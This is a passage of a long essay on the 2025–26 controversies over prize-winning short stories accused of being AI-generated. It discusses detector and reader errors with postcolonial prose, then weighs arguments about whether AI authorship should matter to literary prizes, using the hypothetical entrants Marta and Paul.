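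Misreading alone cannot explain the best-known cases, because Pangram flagged the stories too. If readers often suspected Caribbean stories written by people, a working detector would clear most of them and the suspicion would go no further. A reader's mistake becomes a scandal mainly when the detector is also wrong. The good scores of earlier winners help a little, because they suggest that Pangram would correct many such mistakes, but they don't show how often readers make them.

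Nobody seems to have measured whether readers are more likely to mistake human fiction for AI writing when its English is unfamiliar to them. The study that identified five expert readers of AI text tested them on articles from American publications, so it doesn't show how they would do with fiction from Harare or Port of Spain. A suitable experiment would mix AI-generated stories with human ones written before ChatGPT in several countries, and ask readers from each country to sort them. If American readers wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the Trinidadian stories and 5 per cent of the American ones, while Trinidadian readers showed no such gap, unfamiliarity would be the likely cause.

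### The charge of a formula

A different argument is that juries may have rewarded one kind of postcolonial story, set in a former colony and heavy with landscape and hardship, for so long that a language model can now imitate it.

In *How to read postcolonial writing* (Africa Is Country, May 2026), Lina Abushouk argues that because a language model predicts likely sentences, a request for literary fiction about the Caribbean will produce the most probable version of it, with a dense atmosphere, hard labour and patient poverty. Such a story can convince a jury, she says, only because publishers and prizes had already turned "authentic" postcolonial prose into a set of conventions. She thinks judges' phrases such as "richly evocative" no longer describe the sentences they praise. She compares the case with that of the Nigerian novelist Amos Tutuola, whose British publisher in the 1950s, in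 her account, valued his supposedly incorrect English as a sign of authenticity.

Several of the Commonwealth judges come from the same regions as the writers, which might seem to count against this argument. Abushouk replies that people in those regions can absorb the same assumptions and reproduce them "from within". That may be true, but it makes the argument hard to refute, because a jury of either outsiders or insiders would confirm it.

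The writer M. L. Kejera, who was shortlisted for the prize in 2020, worried about having got there with a formula and reread every winning story since 2012 to test the charge. Most had little plot, paused for characters to reflect, and were full of longing for someone far away. They also tended to get to the point within two paragraphs, which Kejera attributes to first readers, often volunteers, who must judge hundreds of stories quickly. Otherwise the stories varied a good deal. "A Day in the Death" tells the story of a worker's suicide in Singapore backwards, "Black Milk" has a bird that takes the form of a woman, and "The Last Diver on Earth" is science fiction.

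Kejera concluded that the stories could hardly be called formulaic. This is the most direct evidence on the question, but it comes from one reader who has a personal stake in the answer and read only the winners. If the prize prefers a formula, winners would differ from rejected stories from the same countries, but only the Foundation has the rejected ones.

Critics also disagree about what to call the supposed formula. Katy Waldman wrote in *The New Yorker* that Nazir's story had the mustiest clichés of "postcolonial melodrama", including a pathetic, violent husband and a subjugated young bride, and speculated about the prompt that might have produced them. Ghosal (2026) objects to the label in *The Melodrama of AI Authorship*, arguing that American critics have treated restrained, minimalist prose as the ideal since the 1980s and readily dismiss fuller styles as melodrama when the writer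 is postcolonial or queer. A writer who can't assume that readers know the setting has good reason to describe more of it. Ghosal also doubts that a language model can produce melodrama, because its prose is emotionally flat.

The formula argument tends to help accused writers, even when the people making it are rude about their work. If a style is so well established that a machine can copy it, an ambitious person can learn it too, from years of winning stories. Finding the formula in a story is then almost no evidence of who wrote it. Kejera notes that the case against Kundizeza nevertheless included "the presence of stereotypes about African life common among outsiders" as evidence. That evidence is weak if prizes have been rewarding such stereotypes in human writers.

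In the archive test, Pangram flagged none of the Commonwealth winners from before 2025, so the supposed formula alone evidently does not trigger the detector. The formula could still exist, because it consists mostly of settings, characters and events, whereas Pangram responds to wording.

### Caribbean and African writers disagree

Wakatama told *The Atlantic* that she would believe Kundizeza if he said he was telling the truth, especially as "the accusers are not coming from amongst our own people". Her description of the accusers fit the magazine but not the Commonwealth dispute, in which a Nigerian critic, Chimezie Chike, was among the first to accuse Nazir.

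Some Caribbean writers also took that accusation seriously. Global Voices reports that Hosein was furious with the Commonwealth Foundation for standing by Nazir. Hosein is a judge for the 2026 story contest of the Brooklyn Caribbean Literary Festival, which forbids entrants to use a language model even for editing or summarising. Some other writers from the region welcomed that rule. They have an interest in it, because the regional prize is one of the few free ways for a Caribbean writer to reach international readers, and a chatbot's story could take it from them.

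Others were angrier with the institutions. In *The AI-Induced Granta/Commonwealth Controversy*, the Nigerian writer Salmah Salam Oiza calls for "accountability, reflection, and correction" and tells new writers of colour that their legitimacy does not depend on a prize or a magazine. In *Should We Care If African Writers Are Using AI?* (2026), the Nigerian journalist Michael Aromolaran thinks the African literary scene has yet to rethink its old assumptions about authenticity. In Latin America, Tipismana Urbano criticised intellectuals who treated the case against Silva Rojas only as racism, which she saw as a way to avoid facing the technology.

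Okungbowa asks why the word of Kundizeza, his peers and his judges counted for less than a machine's output, and why people accepted his vindication only after a review whose methods came from the Global North. The first complaint is partly justified, given how quickly *The Atlantic* published the score. Doyle Calhoun, in a *New York Times* essay that Gaertner quotes, similarly asks people to approach a text in the manner of "a willing reader, not of a coroner performing an autopsy".

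The complaint about the review is less convincing. Zimbabwean and British writers both save drafts and send emails, and the trustees who examined Kundizeza's drafts and emails were defending an African prize under a Zimbabwean chair. The other shortlisted writers, who were also African, would have had the most to lose from a false denial. If the trustees had taken the winner's word, they would have had no evidence to show those writers.

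## Does it matter who or what wrote the winning story?

The other writers on a shortlist have a practical reason to care who wrote the winning story, because one of them might have won instead. A reader who enjoyed the story may not care. In October 2026, Prospect asked its podcast audience, "Would you care if AI wrote your favourite novel?" People who answer yes have several reasons, some of which apply to far fewer cases than others.

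Suppose Marta writes every sentence of her story about a ferry mechanic herself. Another entrant, Paul, asks a chatbot for a story about a ferry mechanic and, by an extraordinary coincidence, gets the same 3,000 words. Both enter a prize that bans AI, and the organisers know how each story was written. The judges think the story is the best they have read. Because the two texts are identical, any reason for treating Marta and Paul differently has to come from something other than the prose.

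### The writers who lost

The British author Ian Leslie (2026) argued in *Why Writers Should Use AI More* that prize organisers should check a suspicious winner because they owe it to the entrants who did their own writing. The science fiction writer Jason Sanford (2025) likewise argued in *SFWA changes Nebula Award rules to allow partial LLM usage* that, because a final ballot has a limited number of places, every partly AI-written story on it takes a place from a story that a person wrote.

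Only one writer from each region can win the Commonwealth prize, so if Paul wins, someone who kept the rules misses out on the money and attention. Publishing as a whole is different, because one more novel in the shops needn't push another out.

Chess has a real version of Marta and Paul. A player may find the same move a computer would have suggested, and nobody can tell from the move alone where it came from. Nabeel Qureshi points out in the New Statesman's *Art against the machine* (2026) that chess organisers have tightened their checks rather than simply trusting the players. More people play chess than ever, although computers have been better at it for decades.

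One reply is that entrants never had equal help. *Writing & Publishing Awards Have Difficult Decisions to Make Regarding AI*, by the publishing commentator Jane Friedman, quotes a reader, Don Jones, who asks whether writers should also have to reveal that an award-winning spouse edits their work, or that they could afford a very expensive editor. This is a fair complaint about competitions, but it doesn't excuse Paul, who promised not to use AI and then did. It also shows that the unfairness depends on the rules. If they had allowed chatbots, Marta might still think the rules were bad, but Paul would not have cheated her.

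### Looking for writers or for texts

When the science fiction association SFWA (2025) first announced its rule on language models, it said its Nebula Awards were meant to "honor writers and the work they create", not the models that writers use. Dancey-Downs takes the same view in the title of her *Prospect* article, which contrasts writers with machines.

This reason is strongest for prizes that look for new talent, because the award is partly a bet on what the winner will write next. Marta can probably write another good story, and the money would buy her some time to do it. Paul could ask for another one too, but so could any publisher with the same chatbot, for a few cents, so the jury would not have discovered a new writer by choosing him. In The Conversation's *Book prizes*, a former freelance novelist gives a more basic reason for prizes, which is to get money to "actual writers writing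 actual books", since it is almost impossible to earn a living from books.

*And the winner isn't*, published in the Australian literary magazine Overland, argues that prizes are bad at spreading income and encouraging new voices because established authors and large publishers win most of them. That criticism applies less to a free, anonymous competition like the Commonwealth prize, where many finalists are beginners.

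A better reply is that some people who use AI are writers who will produce more books. In *Confessions of an award-winning AI memoirist* (2026), Luke Stoffel, whose AI-assisted memoir won a medal from the independent publishers' association IBPA, says he has seven manuscripts. A jury that backed him would be backing someone with a career. The argument about careers therefore counts against Paul, who typed one request, but not against everyone who uses a chatbot. It also matters less for a prize whose main purpose is to tell the public what to read.

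### A story from someone's life

Leslie also thinks that people have to believe a human wrote a story before they can care about it, and that an AI-generated story can therefore be good only in the most superficial sense. Alex Treuber, who won a 2026 PEN prize for emerging writers, says in PEN America's *What Can Writers Do That AI Can't?* that writers can "really speak to the human mind and the human experience".

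Suppose Marta's father worked on ferries and one day stopped coming home. Her readers would learn something about how that felt from a person who lived through it. Readers who found out that Paul's story was written by a chatbot, which never had a father, would have to stop treating the story as anyone's experience, even though the text was the same.

But fiction writers make things up, and Marta may never have met a ferry mechanic. *On AI, Literature and the Myth of Human Exceptionalism* (2026), a defence of AI-generated literature in the online Caribbean writing magazine PREE, argues that people are moved by stories they cannot verify, and that billions have built their lives around accounts of miracles. This shows that a story can be powerful without being demonstrably true, but not that readers are indifferent to where it comes from, because religious believers usually care a great deal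 about that.

Leslie's claim about readers is also too strong. In the experiments, an AI label lowered ratings only slightly, and people who knew that AI had written a story gave up as much money to read its ending as people who did not know.

Knowing that a machine wrote a story can make it more interesting. In March 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted a short story by one of its models. In *Can OpenAI do creative writing?*, the journalist Mathew Ingram thought the model's fiction was pretty good and cited the novelist Jeanette Winterson, who found beauty in the story's "understanding of its lack of understanding". Another writer replied in Counter Craft's *MFA vs. LLM* that nobody would have cared about the same story if it had appeared in a literary magazine under a human name. If that is right, Winterson was also responding to the fact that a machine wrote it. A machine's reflections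 on what it lacks would be much more ordinary if a person had invented them.

Some critics argue, more radically, that a text is meaningless without an author's intention. In 1982 the literary theorists Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagined waves leaving a poem by Wordsworth on a beach, and argued that marks nobody intended only look like language. Michaels has often returned to this scenario, according to *What if?*, a response to his work. By this reasoning, Paul's entry only resembles a story, unlike Marta's. Ryan Heuser, whose argument appears in jilltxt's *Do LLMs normalise or idealise?*, rejects the idea that meaning requires an author's intention. The comparison with the beach is also inexact, because Paul asked for a story and chose to submit it. He therefore meant something by it as a whole, even if he meant nothing by any particular sentence.

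### Effort and "cognitive debt"

The speakers in the *Prospect* episode also ask whether struggle is a necessary part of writing, and discuss "cognitive debt", the skill that people lose later if they let a machine do their thinking now. In a comment on *The literary world needs to wake*, from the literary newsletter The Common Reader, a reader who signs himself Ted C. compares a writer who has AI finish a story to someone at the gym whose spotter lifts most of the weight. That person hasn't lifted 200 pounds and will stay weak. In *Author Shifa Saltagi Safadi on the Things AI Could Never Do*, the children's author recalls hearing pupils at a school where she used to teach read out text that she was sure was AI-generated. They couldn't answer basic questions about their topic.

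This is a good reason for Paul to write his own stories, but a weak one for a jury to reject the story he submitted. If he never learns to write, the loss is mostly his, and juries don't usually reject a winning story because its author would have learned more by working differently. Ted C. himself concedes that the struggle may matter less to readers.

His comparison suggests a better argument. Spectators at a weightlifting contest applaud the lifter, even though a crane could raise the barbell just as high, and perhaps a prize similarly honours what the writer did. But then the jury would need to know how hard the writer worked, which may have little to do with AI. If Marta wrote her story in one afternoon, while Paul rejected forty drafts over two weeks before the chatbot produced the same text, a jury that rewarded effort would have to choose Paul.

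Defenders of AI writing often describe the work people put into it. The founders of the Prix Pascal write in their manifesto that the demands of form still exist but have moved to conception, direction, choice and rejection. Stoffel, who is dyslexic and could not afford an editor, says he fights with the machine every day to improve the work. He thinks AI lowered the bar "for access" and not for talent. One of Friedman's readers describes helping a retired doctor with his autobiography. The doctor is 92 and can no longer read after two strokes. They record their conversations, a chatbot organises the notes, and the doctor listens to each chapter and changes it. After 95 sessions they had 68,000 words.

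Hardly anyone would call the doctor lazy, but his book is AI-assisted, so it does little to support Paul's argument. The podcast ends by explaining the "human sandwich", a common phrase for work that a person starts and finishes while AI does the middle. The person's share can take two minutes or two years, so readers can't tell much about effort from the label.

### Books used without permission

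Dancey-Downs writes that the word "ethical" rings hollow when companies train language models on stolen work. A British campaign, Don't Steal This Book, published a paperback with 88 pages of authors' names followed by 86 blank pages, which stand for what will be left if the government legalises such training. The Society of Authors, which represents British writers, left an ethical AI charter barely a week after helping to launch it, because its members protested.

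The novelist Lionel Shriver (2026), in *We've already given up on novels*, found that the AI company Anthropic had used 11 of her books without permission. Under a settlement, she may receive about $3,000 for each, before costs. Friedman puts the settlement at $1.5 billion, enough for about 500,000 books at that rate. But a British novelist said that four of her novels had missed the cut-off date, and that many other British writers would get nothing because nobody had registered their books in the United States.

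This grievance becomes more personal in a competition, because Marta's earlier stories may be among the texts that trained Paul's chatbot. He would then be competing against her with the help of her own work, which she never agreed to let him use.

Ingram does not think training on books is theft, although he admits most of his colleagues disagree. Friedman thinks licensing deals and lawsuits will compensate many authors in time. Neither reply does much to answer writers who would have refused to license their work at any price.

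A more serious problem is that the consent argument doesn't fit the question about prizes well. It applies equally to a writer who takes a whole story from the chatbot, a writer who takes only the name of a ferry, and a publisher who uses the same chatbot to write rejection letters. It would no longer apply if a company trained a model only on books whose authors had agreed, even if that model produced the same story for Paul. The lack of consent is therefore a good reason to object to today's chatbots, but not to machine writing in general.

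### "Output, not process"

On the other side, Friedman prefers to treat writers as professionals who choose their own tools, and to "judge based on output, not process". The judges chose the story they liked best, and a detector's score doesn't change its text. Stoffel's memoir got good reviews from critics who, he says, all knew about the AI. He thinks the industry judges "the confession", because agents and publishers lost interest when he showed them how he had made the book.

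This is the most direct argument for treating Marta and Paul alike, and it is right about literary quality. If Marta's story is moving, so is Paul's. But a good text is not enough to earn its entrant a prize. Suppose a third entrant, Lena, copies a forgotten story from an old magazine and submits it as her own. Almost everyone would take the prize away from her, even though the story is as good as it ever was.

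Friedman could answer that plagiarism has a victim, the writer whose story Lena took. That is true, but this answer requires asking who lost out and who gave permission, the same questions Paul's critics ask. Judges also often praise a story as original, which they cannot establish from its words alone.

Identical texts may also have different legal status. In the United States, a story that a chatbot writes from a simple prompt generally gets no copyright, whereas Marta owns the copyright in hers. If publication is part of the prize, the publisher could stop others from reprinting Marta's story but perhaps not Paul's. The difference shrinks when a person does much of the writing. Friedman notes that the US Copyright Office accepts works made with AI assistance, and she suspects that publishers exaggerate the copyright problem to discourage AI use.

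### Was there ever a single author?

Authors have always had help. Editors rewrite sentences and friends suggest endings. Digital Watch's *Will AI turn novel-writing into a collaborative process*, a summary of a longer article, mentions the thriller writer James Patterson, who produces many books with collaborators. According to *The question of AI authorship* (2026), the legal scholars Carys Craig and Ian Kerr argued in 2021 that the Romantic picture of a solitary creator misrepresents authorship, and that the law should see authorship as something that happens between people.

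All this makes it hard to object to Marta taking one name from a chatbot, but it does little to defend Paul. If he had paid a student to write the entire story, nobody would call that normal editing, and a promise that the entry was his own original work would be false. A prize can accept that authorship is always mixed and still require the entrant to have written most of the sentences.

### What Barthes argued

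The title of the *Prospect* episode, *AI has killed the author*, alludes to *The Death of the Author*, an essay by the French critic Roland Barthes (1967). The speakers also play on Barthes's title when they discuss the "dearth" of the author. Barthes begins with a sentence about femininity from *Sarrasine*, a story by Balzac, and asks who is speaking. It could be the hero, Balzac the man, Balzac the author or the wisdom of the time. Barthes answers that we shall never know, because writing destroys "every point of origin".

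Barthes was attacking critics' habit of treating an author's life as a full explanation of the work. In his view, a text has no single message put there by its author. It is "a tissue of quotations drawn from the innumerable centres of culture", and the reader holds these quotations together. He replaces the Author with a "scriptor", who comes into existence with the text. The scriptor has no passions or feelings, only an "immense dictionary" from which to draw endless writing.

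People now understandably read Barthes's idea of the death of the author as a description of a chatbot. Crooked Timber's *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author* (2025) adds, in its subtitle, that the theory was just a few decades early. Barthes also approved of the Surrealists' automatic writing, in which writers work as fast as possible without knowing what comes next.

Barthes's essay does support the claim that a reader can interpret Marta's and Paul's stories in the same way without needing to know which is which, because he writes that a text's unity lies "not in its origin but in its destination". Anyone who finds this convincing should reject the view that Paul's story is meaningless because nobody intended its sentences.

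But Barthes was writing about what texts mean, and a prize also involves a promise and a sum of money. Nothing in the essay implies that Paul may break a rule he agreed to. Barthes doesn't favour machines over people either, since he denies even human authors authority over what their own books mean. Literary prizes are part of the culture he criticised as "tyrannically centred on the author". A jury that took him seriously would more likely announce a title and no name than give the award to Paul instead of Marta.

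"The Death of the Author" is also a problem for readers who accuse a story of being AI-generated. Barthes mocked critics who thought that finding the author explained the text. A reader who explains a strange simile by saying ChatGPT wrote it is doing something very similar, because the simile is just as strange, or as good, whoever or whatever wrote it.

In practice most readers have not followed Barthes. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), an experiment in which Czech speakers guessed whether people or AI had written poems, says the author "seems hard to kill". In 2023 the Canadian novelist Stephen Marche produced a novella, *Death of an Author*, with AI tools, which wrote 95 per cent of it, according to an interview by Penn (2023). Despite its title, the novella came out under an author's name, the invented Aiden Marchine.

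### Bad writing by anyone

Many critics of "The Serpent in the Grove" thought the row over AI missed the point. The New Statesman's *Don't blame AI for bad writing* (2026) says the real problem is prose that reads as if AI wrote it, whether or not it did, and the judges who admired it. A piece on the Indian news site ThePrint similarly called the story "bad in the original way writing is bad" because it imitated an idea of good literary fiction. Friedman also blames the judges' taste.

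This argument has the advantage that nobody needs to accuse the author of anything. It may also explain how an AI-generated story could win a prize. According to the *New Statesman* essay, publishers increasingly choose books for their subject matter and neglect the writing. A chatbot can easily supply a subject, so it would do well with a jury that chose stories the same way.

The chair of the Commonwealth panel and its Caribbean judge are both novelists, so this case doesn't fit the essayist's claim that judging panels full of television personalities and influencers are also to blame. If the two novelists' taste was at fault, then professional writers can have poor taste too.

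Better taste would also help only as long as AI-generated stories are worse than the best human ones. Trained writers have already preferred short excerpts from a fine-tuned model to excerpts by other trained writers. Marta's and Paul's story is assumed to be good, so a jury with perfect taste would choose it and still not know what to do about Paul.

### If the rules allowed AI

The table shows which of these arguments would still give a jury a reason to prefer Marta if the prize allowed AI and Paul said openly what he did.

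| Argument | If the rules ban AI | If they allow it and Paul discloses it |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness to other entrants | Favours Marta | No difference |
| Finding new writers | Favours Marta | Favours Marta, unless the prize looks for skill with AI |
| Someone's experience | Favours Marta, for readers who care about it | The same, but readers can decide for themselves |
| Effort | Favours whoever worked harder | Favours whoever worked harder |
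| Consent of other authors | Favours Marta, if the model's makers lacked permission | The same |
| The text is unchanged | No difference | No difference |
| Authorship was always mixed | No difference in principle, but Paul wrote no sentences | The same |
| Bad writing is bad | No difference | No difference |

The Prix Pascal allows entrants to use AI. Dancey-Downs calls it "a dispiriting provocation" and suggests that an entrant need only type a prompt into ChatGPT for a chance of being published. The entry rules roughly permit that, but the founders write in their manifesto that a machine's ability to produce a text proves nothing, and that they will reward works an author could not have written alone.

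The founders have no ready answer to Dancey-Downs's objection about consent, because none of the manifesto's five aims concerns the writers whose books trained the models. The organisers could address the objection by accepting only models whose makers had permission to use their training texts.
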